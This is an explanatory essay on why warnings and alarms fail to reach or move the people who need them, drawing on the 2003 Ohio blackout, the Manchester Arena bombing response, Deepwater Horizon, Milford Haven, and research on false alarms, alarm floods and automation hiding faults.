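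MISO had been receiving FirstEnergy's data all afternoon. Its alarms showed that circuit breakers had opened, but its operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the important ones. The program meant to calculate the state of the whole region was not working properly, partly because a third utility had not posted the loss of one of its own lines. MISO, AEP and PJM each had part of the information, and each dealt with FirstEnergy by telephone, one call at a time.

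The first sign that anyone in the control room doubted the computers came at 15:42. The Task Force's simulations suggest that cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. By 16:05, the cut needed had grown to 1,500 megawatts, more than a fifth of what the area was using.

Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into its lines, had not studied how vulnerable the area was, and had never drilled its operators for a major disturbance. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but nobody declared an emergency or cut power to any customers. The case is good evidence of how a warning can fail to reach the person who needs it, but weaker evidence that a timely warning would have prevented the blackout.

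### Alarm systems that fail silently

An operator hears from an alarm system only when something changes, so silence can mean that nothing has changed or that the system is dead. The length of the silence helps to tell which. Suppose, with invented figures, that routine alarms arrive at random, one every ten minutes on average, and that at any moment there is one chance in 1,000 that the system has failed. A working system stays silent for t minutes with probability e^(−t/10), and a dead one with probability 1. By Bayes' rule

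P(dead | silent for t minutes) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × e^(−t/10))

which is 2% after half an hour, 29% after an hour and 89% after an hour and a half. Silence that is reassuring at first becomes alarming if it lasts.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry body that then wrote the grid's voluntary rules, holds the operators partly responsible for not noticing that no new alarms arrived after 14:14. It says they took more than 90 minutes to suspect a problem with the alarms, while the Task Force's times give 88. The criticism has some merit, but the operators would have had to notice missing alarms while the telephone kept ringing. At least one operator also said he was used to alarms being slow or failing.

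A machine is better than a person at noticing an absence. The usual method is a heartbeat, a message that the monitor sends at fixed intervals. A separate program raises an alarm when the messages stop. That program has to run on different equipment, or the same fault may stop both. The heartbeat also has to come from the part of the system that delivers alarms. FirstEnergy's restart diagnostics confirmed only that a process existed. A test alarm sent through the whole chain to an operator's screen would have shown whether the process worked.

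The Task Force's interim report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, had already named FirstEnergy's lack of any procedure for keeping operators aware of the state of their monitoring tools. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the final report made 46 recommendations, with mandatory reliability rules at the top. Several of the others dealt with the afternoon's silences. The Task Force wanted:

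- training for operators and computer staff in recognising abnormal behaviour by their automation
- spoken procedures by which computer staff would warn operators of any fault that might affect their view of the grid
- standing hotlines in emergencies, in place of one-to-one calls
- common definitions of "normal", "alert" and "emergency", because on the day the companies had not agreed which of these they were in

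Congress made the rules enforceable in a 2005 law, and the first mandatory standards took effect in 2007. A later standard, in force since 2018, directly addresses the Ohio failure. It requires each grid operator to have a monitor that notifies the people in the control room when the alarm processor fails, so paging only the computer staff is no longer enough.

It is hard to show how much this has helped, because large blackouts are rare and the same law also brought penalties, tree-trimming rules and more training. The record is also mixed. In September 2011, after the rules had become mandatory, the loss of one line in Arizona led within minutes to a blackout that affected about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and part of Mexico. Federal and industry investigators again found operators who could not see in real time what was happening on their neighbours' systems.

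### Manchester, 22 May 2017

At 22:31 a suicide bomber murdered 22 people in the foyer of the Manchester Arena, known as the City Room, as people were leaving a concert. Sir John Saunders, a retired judge, chaired the public inquiry. The second volume of its report, published in November 2022, covers the emergency response.

The overseer that night was the force duty officer, an inspector in Greater Manchester Police's control room. At 22:47 he declared Operation Plato, the agreed response to a suspected marauding attack, in which terrorists move through a place killing people. The declaration affects every emergency service because it leads commanders to divide the scene into zones by danger and decide who may enter each. He did not tell the ambulance or fire service that he had made it.

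Ambulance commanders therefore sent people to the arena without knowing that the police had declared an attack of this kind. Only three paramedics went into the City Room before the last living casualty left it at 23:39. The fire service's liaison officer had heard reports of a possible gunman and was afraid of sending crews into an attack. He tried to phone the force duty officer but could not get through. He gathered his crews at a fire station about three miles away, and the first of them reached the arena at 00:37, more than two hours after the explosion. The fire service's control room did not pass on to him information it had about the response at the arena.

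The previous section's formula for a silent colleague depends on a, the probability that someone who does not know will ask. In Manchester the liaison officer did his best to ask, but the inspector's line was engaged, so the inspector could not tell that he had tried. A sender can trust silence to mean that the other party knows only if that party has both a reason to ask and a way of asking.

The inspector told the inquiry that he had deliberately kept the declaration to himself. The rules might have obliged paramedics and unarmed police to leave the City Room, and he wanted them to stay with the wounded. Lord Kerslake's 2018 review of the response had praised him for letting them stay. Saunders did not accept that the silence was deliberate. He found that the inspector had missed the step because he had far too much to do. The police had good reason to expect this, because earlier exercises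 had shown that a single duty officer could be overwhelmed. In one of them, a year before the bombing, word of an Operation Plato declaration had been slow to reach the other services.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the inspector was overloaded, somebody else in the control room should pass on the declaration automatically. If he chose silence, the remedy is to assure duty officers that sharing a declaration does not mean that everyone must withdraw. Under the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP), the doctrine in force in 2017, the police, fire and ambulance services were already supposed to meet at one place, communicate, coordinate, assess the risks jointly and share their awareness of the situation. Their control room supervisors were to speak to one another as early as possible. The inspector could have told the other services about the declaration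 and agreed with them that the paramedics should stay. Keeping it from them may have spared the paramedics an order to leave, but it also meant that their commanders had no say in the risk the paramedics took.

Saunders made more than a hundred recommendations, many of them about relieving the duty officer and contact between control rooms. The best evidence on what helps comes from *Information sharing in interteam responses to disaster*, in which Waring, Alison and colleagues (2018) observed 1,000 British responders during a nine-hour exercise simulating a train that had derailed and hit a building. They recorded the senior commanders' meetings and had eight specialists rate them. Each emergency service had its own radio channel, and news on one channel reached the other agencies at the command centre only if a commander chose to say it aloud in a meeting.

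These meetings lasted an average of 26 minutes for the tactical commanders and 32 for the strategic commanders above them. The first strategic meeting ran long because people were waiting for news from a tactical meeting that had overrun. The last living casualty in Manchester left the City Room 68 minutes after the explosion, so two such meetings would have taken nearly all of that time. Waring and colleagues found that commanders shared information later when they had a poor grasp of the situation or expressed themselves badly. Sharing improved when they spelled out what each service could do and what it needed to know. The study covered one exercise and had no comparison group, so it can suggest habits worth teaching but cannot show how many minutes they save.

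### Deepwater Horizon, 20 April 2010

In Ohio and Manchester, someone had the crucial fact but did not pass it on or could not get others to believe it. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, several people had the evidence on their screens at once.

BP had hired the rig from Transocean to drill the Macondo well, and on 20 April the crew was preparing to seal the well temporarily and leave. The weight of the heavy drilling fluid, called mud, had been holding back the oil and gas. Before replacing the mud with seawater, the crew had to find out whether the cement at the bottom would hold on its own. Crews check this with a negative pressure test, in which they reduce the pressure in the well. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows. If the pressure rises again, something is getting in.

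Roberts, Flin and Cleland (2015), in *Everything was fine*, examined ten accounts of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, including official reports, company investigations and court testimony, to work out what the crew understood at each stage.

| Time | What happened | What people supposed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pm | The crew meets to go over the job | They expect the test to pass. Nobody explains what to do if it fails |
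| 5 pm | The pressure in the drill pipe will not fall below 260. With the pipe closed it climbs to 1,262 in six minutes | The crew suspects a leak higher up, in the riser that joins the rig to the well |
| 5:17 pm | The rig stops pumping mud to a supply ship | The drill crew hears of it. Nobody tells the mud logger, whose job is to track the volumes |
| 5:30 pm | The pressure falls to zero, but 15 barrels flow out, and then it rises to 773 | Nobody has worked out that about 3.5 barrels would be acceptable |
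| 5:50 pm | The crew opens a second pipe, the kill line. Pressure in the drill pipe climbs to 1,400 over 40 minutes | BP's man on the rig wants to see what happens |
| 6:35 pm | The crew and BP's representatives confer | A trusted supervisor blames a "bladder effect", mud pressing on a rubber seal, and says it happens all the time |
| 7:15 pm | The kill line shows no flow for half an hour. The drill pipe still shows 1,400 | They take the kill line as proof that the well is sound |
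| 8 pm | BP's representatives accept the test | The crew begins replacing the mud with seawater |
| 9:20 pm | The supervisor's own superior telephones him to ask about the test | The supervisor answers that "everything was fine" |
| 9:45 pm | An assistant driller telephones the superior | The well has blown out |
| 9:49 pm | The first explosion | |

The two gauges should have agreed, but one read 1,400 and the other zero, and the crew believed the one that fitted the result they expected. Eleven people died. Industry experts have since rejected the bladder effect as an explanation for the difference, and the kill line probably read zero because heavy fluid had plugged it.

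The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded that oil and gas were entering the well from about 8:52 pm. From 9:01, about 40 minutes before mud reached the rig floor, the pressure in the drill pipe rose slowly while the pumps ran at a constant rate, which should have made anyone watching suspicious. The driller had the data in front of him, and the mud logger, a contractor's employee, was there largely to watch the same figures. BP's representatives could call them up on the rig, and BP and its partners in the well could also see them ashore in real time.

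At about the time the inflow began, one of BP's representatives was on the phone with an engineer in Houston. According to the commission's chief counsel, who had notes of BP's own interviews, the engineer objected that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. The representative replied that he was satisfied with the test. Like AEP, the engineer had a correct doubt but dropped it when the person on site reassured him.

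Roberts and colleagues counted 344 signs of situation awareness, good or bad, in their sources. Of these, 153 concerned understanding events, 139 perceiving them and 52 anticipating them. They conclude that the crew saw many of the warning signs but misunderstood them. The conclusion is plausible, but the counts add little support. The key men died, so the researchers had to infer their thoughts from survivors and from lawyers' questions, and they sorted the evidence into categories from their own earlier model. Their analysis also stops at 8 pm, so it explains why the crew trusted the well but not why so many people missed the inflow.

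The rig's mud loggers were nominally independent watchers, but they depended on the drill crew to know what their figures meant. One had been concerned that pumping mud to the ship during the afternoon would spoil her measurements of the flow. She could have trusted the measurements again once the pumping stopped, but nobody told her that it had. After 8 pm, when a different mud logger was watching, the crew sent the returning fluid from one tank to another, which again made the volumes hard to follow.

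American regulators responded by requiring companies to submit their negative pressure test procedures and pass criteria in advance, so that a crew could no longer decide afterwards what counted as success. In 2016 they also required qualified staff ashore to watch live data from certain wells and to be able to reach the rig. A 2019 revision dropped much of the detail and left companies to write their own monitoring plans. Blowouts on this scale are so rare that their absence since then is weak evidence that either rule works. Data was already going ashore in 2010, and the rule about test criteria deals more directly with what went wrong at 6:35 pm.

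### How the warnings went astray

The Ohio pages are the clearest case of an alert sent to whoever maintains the equipment. FirstEnergy had considered who could repair each server, but not which operators needed it to see the grid. The same thing can happen without computers. On the rig, news that the pumping had stopped reached the drill crew, who needed it for their next task, but did not reach the mud logger, who needed it to interpret her instruments.

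NERC notes that no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to warn its overseer, MISO, that it had lost a critical control-room function. Manchester had a doctrine that imposed such a duty, but it failed because the duty fell on the busiest man in the building. A duty to inform should rest on someone who will still have time for it when things go wrong.

Several watchers can also each rely on the others to act. John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) had students listen over an intercom while another student, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

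If each listener acts independently, the chance that at least one goes for help is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is each person's chance of going and n is the number of listeners. That chance is 85% with one listener, 86% with two (1 − 0.38²) and 84% with five (1 − 0.69⁵). The four extra listeners did not improve the victim's chance of getting help, because each person became less likely to act by about enough to cancel the benefit of having more listeners.

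Control-room staff have a job to do, unlike students who overhear a stranger, so the exact cancellation should not be expected on a rig or a power grid. But like the students, AEP, MISO and an engineer in Houston could not see whether anyone else was already acting. Adding a watcher makes a process safer only if the watcher knows that nobody else will act first, or can see whether they have. Each kind of warning should therefore have one named person who must act on it, with the others as a reserve.

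### Acknowledgement of receipt

None of the senders in these cases had an agreed way to confirm that the message had arrived. The possible meanings of an acknowledgement match the four listener states described earlier. A paging system can confirm that a device received the message. A button press shows that someone noticed it. Repeating the message back shows that the recipient caught the words, and a fitting action, such as starting to shed load, suggests that they understood it. Systems often record a weaker sign, and their users mistake it for a stronger one.

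Requiring an acknowledgement helps only if the sender stays responsible until it arrives and has instructions for what to do if it doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supervisor answers a page within five minutes 70% of the time. If the monitor pages her once and stops, nobody answers within five minutes 30% of the time. If it pages a second person after five minutes without an answer, and a third after ten, and each is as likely to answer as she is, the chance that nobody has answered after fifteen minutes falls to 0.3³, or under 3%. Paging people in turn adds delay, however. On 14 August only nine minutes separated the loss of Hanna–Juniper from the final loss of Star–South Canton, so in a fast emergency the monitor should page all three at once and tell each of them who has answered. People who receive too many such pages will also begin to answer them without reading, as the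 next section discusses.

In an emergency, a North American grid operator who receives an instruction from another operator must now repeat it, and the sender must confirm that the repetition is right. This catches misheard words, such as the wrong name for a line. The rule does not cover reports and questions like those in AEP's calls to FirstEnergy. Covering them would not have helped much, because FirstEnergy's operators heard AEP correctly but did not believe it.

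A contradiction between two control rooms is itself a warning, because one of them must have a faulty picture. FirstEnergy's operators could have settled the matter at 14:32 by looking up the readings from the circuit breakers at their end of the line. They did so at about 15:45, after AEP called to tell them that the line was out for good.

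## How alerts are set, and why people stop acting on them

FirstEnergy's operators trusted an alarm system that had failed, but people can also stop trusting one that works as designed, because most of its alarms are false. The share of false alarms depends on how rare real trouble is and how sensitive someone has made the monitor.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the monitor at the chemical site checks the cooling every ten minutes and turns the readings into one score for how abnormal they look. The score varies even when the cooling is healthy, because the weather changes and sensors drift. It is usually higher when the cooling is failing, but the healthy and failing ranges overlap. An engineer has to choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor sounds.

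Signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, sorts a monitor's results into four kinds. A hit is an alert during a failure, and a miss is silence during one. A false alarm is an alert when nothing is wrong, and a correct rejection is silence when nothing is wrong. The hit rate, H, is the share of failures that trigger an alert. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of problem-free checks that trigger an alert.

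Moving the threshold changes both rates in the same direction. The engineer can raise H without raising F only by improving the monitor, for example with a better sensor. The theory measures a monitor's quality by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average healthy score and the average failing score, in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width,

H = Φ(d′ − c) and F = Φ(−c)

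where c is the threshold, in standard deviations above the healthy average, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The table shows one monitor, with an invented d′ of 3.7, at five thresholds. It covers 100,000 checks over nearly two years, and the cooling is failing during 100 of them.

| Threshold c | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
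|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 99 | 1 | 6,674 | 1.5% |
| 2.05 | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 2.5 | 88 | 12 | 620 | 12% |
| 3 | 76 | 24 | 135 | 36% |
| 3.5 | 58 | 42 | 23 | 71% |

The best row depends on what the errors cost. Total cost is lowest where the failing curve is higher than the healthy curve by the factor

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

with p as the base rate, the proportion of checks at which the cooling is really failing. At a threshold of 2.05 the failing curve is about twice as high as the healthy one. That threshold is therefore right if a miss costs nearly 500 times as much as a false alarm.

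Engineers who build safety systems usually accept many false alarms to avoid a few misses. This is sensible if the only harm from a false alarm is the minute someone spends checking it, but a false alarm also affects how people treat the next alert.

### How many alerts are true

A monitor can sound at any given check in two ways. The cooling is failing and the monitor catches it, which has probability pH, or the cooling is healthy and the monitor sounds anyway, which has probability (1 − p)F. The share of alerts that are true is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

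P(failure | alert) = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

With a base rate of p = 0.001, a hit rate of H = 0.95 and a false alarm rate of F = 0.02, the probability that an alert is real is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.01998), or about 4.5%. The supervisor would get about three alerts a day, and roughly one a week would be real.

A monitor that catches 95% of failures can still be wrong in most of its alerts. The 95% is H, the chance of an alert given a failure, which is easy to confuse with the chance of a failure given an alert. Before the alert, the odds of a failure are 1 to 999. The alert multiplies them by H/F, here 47.5, which brings them to about 1 to 21. The alert is strong evidence, but failures are so rare that it is probably false.

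A second check with the same H and F, whose errors are independent of the first's, multiplies the odds by 47.5 again, to about 2.3 to 1, so 69% of the alerts that pass both checks are real. Together the checks catch 90 of the 100 failures, with 40 false alarms. A single check set to catch 90 would produce about 810 false alarms. Sounding the alert when either check fires catches nearly every failure, but only 2.5% of those alerts are real.

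It is hard to make a second check independent of the first. If half of the first check's false alarms come from a faulty sensor that also feeds the second, the second check repeats all of those, and the share of true alerts rises only to about 8%. A colleague who confirms an alert by looking at the same screen adds little for the same reason. AEP's instruments were a separate check on FirstEnergy's alarms, so the operators should have given AEP's telephone calls more weight.

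### Compliance and reliance

In the early 2000s, the human factors researcher Joachim Meyer named two ways people respond to a monitor. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is carrying on with other work when none does.

A sensible supervisor would base compliance on how often alerts are true, and reliance on how often the monitor's silence is correct. At the tank, only 4.5% of alerts are true, but silence is wrong only about once in 20,000 checks, provided that the alarm system is working. The supervisor therefore has reason to doubt the alerts but almost none to doubt the silence. If people reasoned this way, false alarms would weaken only compliance, and misses would weaken only reliance.

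In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published in *Human Factors* in 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately awkward gauge for readings outside a safe range. The safe range changed with each half-minute trial, and the gauge went outside it in 40 of the 80 trials. One group worked unaided, and each of the other three had a voice alert that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The two faulty alerts were each right on 60% of trials, and the researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

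| Aid | Failures announced (of 40) | False alarms (of 40) | Average response time | Sensitivity (d′) of the students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse on the gauge than students with no aid at all. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alerts, compared with 0.41 with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge before answering. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms. Misses did not reduce compliance, since responses to the miss-prone aid's alerts took only 0.37 seconds.

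The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could have safely ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. More surprisingly, their joystick work suffered even before any alert had sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people lose confidence in the whole system. They also point out that this group heard far more alerts than the miss-prone group, 72 against 8, and that the interruptions alone may have disrupted the joystick task.

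The study's conclusion that false alarms do more harm than misses holds for the gauge. On the joystick, average error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, but with only about eight students in each group, that difference could be chance. The aid also sounded on 80% of trials without a failure, and the gauge failed on half of all trials. Both rates are much higher than most real monitors would produce.

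Later results are mixed. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler varied how trustworthy alerts and silences were. They found the same lopsided pattern: the trustworthiness of alerts affected reliance, but the trustworthiness of silences did not affect compliance. Stephen Rice (2009) had people search aerial photographs for targets with aids of varying accuracy. Each kind of error reduced both compliance and reliance, though by different amounts.

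Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, concluded instead that a ratio of four false alarms to one miss could be justified, because systems prone to misses appeared to harm performance. In their study, student pilots flew a tracking task while a display warned them of possible collisions. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less but did better on the tracking task.

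Evidence from real control rooms is also less discouraging than the laboratory evidence. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts that warned American controllers of aircraft getting too close, 45% of which were false. Centres with more false alerts had more unanswered alerts, but the study found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or answered more slowly. Controllers often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded. They could judge alerts for themselves using radar, and more than half their alerts were true, so they were in a better position than a supervisor who gets alerts about a tank in another building, only 4.5% of which are true.

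How people behave when they cannot check an alert is clearer. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of their participants answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a habit called probability matching. Suppose the supervisor did the same and could not tell true alerts from false ones. At a threshold of 2.05, the monitor would catch 95 failures in 100, but she would act on only 4 of them. At 3.5, it would catch 58 and she would act on 41. With two independent checks, she would act on about 63. On these assumptions, a single monitor protects the tank far less at the more sensitive threshold.

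### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

People stop acting on alerts because of false alarms, but also because there can be too many alerts to read. This can happen in an emergency, even if most of the alarms are true.

On a Sunday morning in 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. The operators tried to keep running the unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A valve at the outlet of one vessel had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing in and could not drain. The excess escaped into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and overfilled a drum there. A pipe leading from the drum broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded early that afternoon. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

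The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is about one every two and a half seconds, too fast for anyone to read, understand and act on them. The system's designers had given high priority to 87% of its 2,040 alarms, including many that only conveyed information, so the priority labels did little to help operators find the urgent ones.

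The alarm flood only partly explains the accident. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down. The screens gave no overview of the process. The upset had been going on for hours before the last 11 minutes, so the 275 alarms in those minutes better explain why the operators could not recover at the end than why they had not stopped the unit earlier.

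Alarm floods are a general problem. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton and colleagues cite an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute during a major incident at a nuclear power station. Operators at Three Mile Island faced an alarm flood in 1979. A single fault can set off many alarms because the parts of a plant depend on one another. When a pump stops, the flow falls, the temperature rises and a backup starts, and each change may have its own alarm.

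### Limits for control rooms

EEMUA, an association of companies that own and run industrial plants, published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and IEC 62682, the international standard adapted from it, in 2014. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles limits from the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2. These limits apply to each operator's console at a large plant with a central control room. EEMUA issued a fourth edition of its guide in 2024.

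| Measure | Limit | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, stable plant | About 1 (about 2 is sub-optimal) | EEMUA, ISA and IEC |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | ISA and IEC |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Under 1% | ISA and IEC |
| Alarms that stay on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5, or under 10 | ISA and IEC, or EEMUA |
| Mix of priorities among alarms that sound | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | EEMUA, ISA and IEC |

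An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre reports a looser outer limit from EEMUA of 20 alarms in ten minutes, but ABB, a control system maker, reports EEMUA's figure for the first ten minutes after a major upset as under 10. The figure of one alarm in ten minutes is based on the time an operator needs, about ten minutes, to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover.

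If the two operators at Milford Haven had divided the alarms equally, each would have had about 130 in ten minutes, 13 times the level at which a flood begins. Yet 11 minutes of flood is only about 0.1% of a week, well within the 1% limit on time in flood. A plant could have an explosion like Milford Haven's and still meet both that limit and the limit on average rate for the week, exceeding only the limit on the worst ten minutes. An average over a quiet month mainly shows whether the alarms are tolerable when operators least need them.

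The flood limit of ten alarms in ten minutes may be too high. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators can handle that rate only for a short time, and only if each alarm needs a simple response such as starting a spare pump. The magazine describes rates in the hundreds, lasting for hours, as common.

Many plants have struggled to meet the limits in ordinary conditions. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a study for an industry group, the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, covered 37 consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants. During normal operation, about a third of the consoles averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes, about a quarter averaged one or two, and the remaining 40% or so averaged more.

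### Alerts as claims on attention

The limits apply to the number of alarms, but some alarms cause much more work than others. David Woods (1995) treated an alert as a claim on a person's attention. That person is already busy with something else, so the alert should help them judge whether to switch tasks.

Many alerts don't tell people whether they are worth stopping work for. Sarter (2005), in *Graded and Multimodal Interruption Cueing in Support of Preattentive Reference*, summarises the paradox that Woods described. Someone who hears an uninformative alert has to stop working and look into it to find out whether they should have stopped. Woods proposed three tests for a good signal. People should be able to pick it up while they carry on with other work, it should give some idea of what the interruption is about, and they should be able to judge it without giving it their full attention.

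When a buzzer means only "tank 4 abnormal", the supervisor must leave her own display to learn whether a sensor has drifted or the contents will overheat in twenty minutes. A spoken message that tank 4 has lost its cooling and will overheat in twenty minutes would let her decide what to do without leaving her display.

An alert can also be too easy to miss. As Eastern 401 began to lose height, a half-second chime sounded to warn that the aircraft had left its selected altitude. Nobody on the cockpit recording mentioned it. A brief chime carries little information, and the crew were busy with the faulty light.

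Sarter describes an experiment in which 48 people did a visually demanding air traffic control task while other tasks interrupted them. One group got no information about how urgent each interruption was or whether it was a visual task. A second group could ask for this information, and a third got it automatically. The third group did better at the control task. The second group readily asked for the information, and everyone waited longest to start the visual interruptions. However, the information appeared on a screen, so people had to look away from the traffic to read it. Sarter therefore recommends using other senses, such as vibrations on the wrist whose number or strength shows how urgent a message is.

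### The remedies and what they hide

Engineers at a plant with too many alarms usually start by finding and fixing the ones that sound most often. Some of these switch on and off repeatedly because the measured value hovers near the alarm threshold, which engineers call chattering. A short delay before the alarm sounds stops much of this but leaves the operator less time to respond, which matters far more for a fast pressure rise than for a slowly warming tank.

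In a fuller review, known as rationalisation, a team examines each alarm and decides what the operator should do when it sounds. If no action is needed, the message belongs in a log. This removes unnecessary alarms at their source, but it requires people from several disciplines, and alarms accumulate again unless someone controls later changes.

Operators can use alarm priorities to decide what to deal with first, but only if few alarms are high priority. The engineer responsible for a piece of equipment has reason to mark its alarms as high priority, and doesn't have to work with the screen full of high-priority alarms that results when other engineers do the same. Priorities are also set in advance, usually with a normal plant in mind, so a low-priority alarm may be the one that explains an unusual upset. In a flood of alarms, operators are unlikely to reach it.

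Grouping replaces many related alarms with one. If pump B stops, the supervisor could see a single line for the cooling of tank 4 instead of separate lines for pump, flow and temperature. But grouping can hide a new fault in a group that is already showing an alarm. Suppose a technician has acknowledged the group because pump B is down for planned repair. If the standby pump then fails, the line may look the same. The group should sound again for each new alarm, or at least show how many alarms are active.

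Suppression stops an alarm from appearing. Designers can build it in, for example to keep a low-flow alarm off while its pump is deliberately stopped. Operators can also shelve an alarm that is bothering them, though the standards call for a time limit. A shelved alarm stays silent even during a real failure, and a supervisor coming on shift has no reason to ask about an alarm she has never heard. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) has a section on displaying shelved and suppressed alarms, and the outgoing shift should go through the list of these alarms with the incoming shift.

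Of the remedies for false alarms, graded alerts help most. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed them in 1988 as likelihood alarm displays. The monitor estimates how likely an event is and signals, for example, that a failure is possible, probable or certain. Sarter reports that under heavy workload, graded alerts help operators decide when to interrupt their work better than on/off alarms do. She also describes a driving simulator study in which graded collision warnings gave drivers a larger safety margin. Drivers trusted these warnings more, responded less often to nuisance alarms, and were not noticeably more annoyed, although they received more warnings.

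Grading alerts does not always help. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from three levels of alert over two in their cockpit task. Grading could still help the monitor in the first table, which discards information by reporting only that a score has passed 2.05. If the engineer keeps that threshold and adds grades at 3 and 3.5, the same 2,093 alerts divide as follows (all figures invented).

| Score | Real failures | False alarms | Share that are real |
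|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 to 3 | 19 | 1,863 | 1% |
| 3 to 3.5 | 18 | 112 | 14% |
| Above 3.5 | 58 | 23 | 71% |

The supervisor can now go straight to the tank for a top-grade alert, which comes less than once a week, and ask a technician to look into a middle-grade one. But each grade's label has to match the share of its alerts that are real. If the top grade is labelled "certain", she will find it wrong more than a quarter of the time and may begin to discount it too. The 19 real failures in the bottom grade are also harder to find than before, because nearly everyone will learn to ignore an alert that is real once in a hundred times. The monitor can catch some of them by raising the grade as the score climbs, if the failure develops slowly enough.

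## Automation that works silently until it gives back control

A monitor can raise the severity of an alert as a failure develops only if the failure shows in its readings. An automatic controller that corrects for the failure may keep those readings normal.

Suppose the pump cooling tank 4 gradually wears out, losing a tenth of its original strength every hour. The controller keeps the temperature on target by opening the cooling valve further. If the valve normally stands 40% open, the controller has to open it to 40 / (1 − 0.1t) per cent after t hours to deliver the same cooling.

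| Hours | Pump strength | Valve opening | Tank temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | On target |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | On target |
| 4 | 60% | 67% | On target |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | On target |
| 6 | 40% | 100% | About to rise |

A monitor that tracks only the temperature gives no alert for six hours. By then, the pump has lost more than half its strength and the controller cannot add any more cooling. An alert on the valve, set at 60%, would sound after three hours and twenty minutes. It would also sound on a hot afternoon when a healthy pump works harder, so the engineer would do better to compare the valve's position with the position expected for the weather.

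### What automation leaves to people

People in process control knew this problem well by the early 1980s. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is too late to control it. Her wider argument was that designers often regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can, leaving operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks usually include taking over when something goes wrong, so the people designers trust least have to handle the most difficult situations.

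Automation also takes away the practice operators need for taking back control. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it overshoot and oscillate around the target. Such skills fade without use, so someone who has spent months watching may handle the controls like a novice. If the process then begins to oscillate, the operator cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own handling is the cause. Knowledge of the plant fades as well. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had learned their skills under manual control, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

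Operators who control a process by hand also have a sense of where it is heading. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this sense. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation has to act without it.

Watching for problems is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can effectively monitor a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Alarms are therefore necessary, but someone must notice when they fail, and FirstEnergy's operators did not. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person can't check those decisions as fast as the computer makes them.

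Bainbridge recommends that a system shut itself down if the process can be stopped with little loss. Where it can't, as in an aircraft, operators need some manual control on each shift or regular practice in a simulator. The automation should monitor the variables it controls for unusual movement, and its failures should be obvious. The most successful automation may need the most operator training, because its operators so rarely have to intervene.

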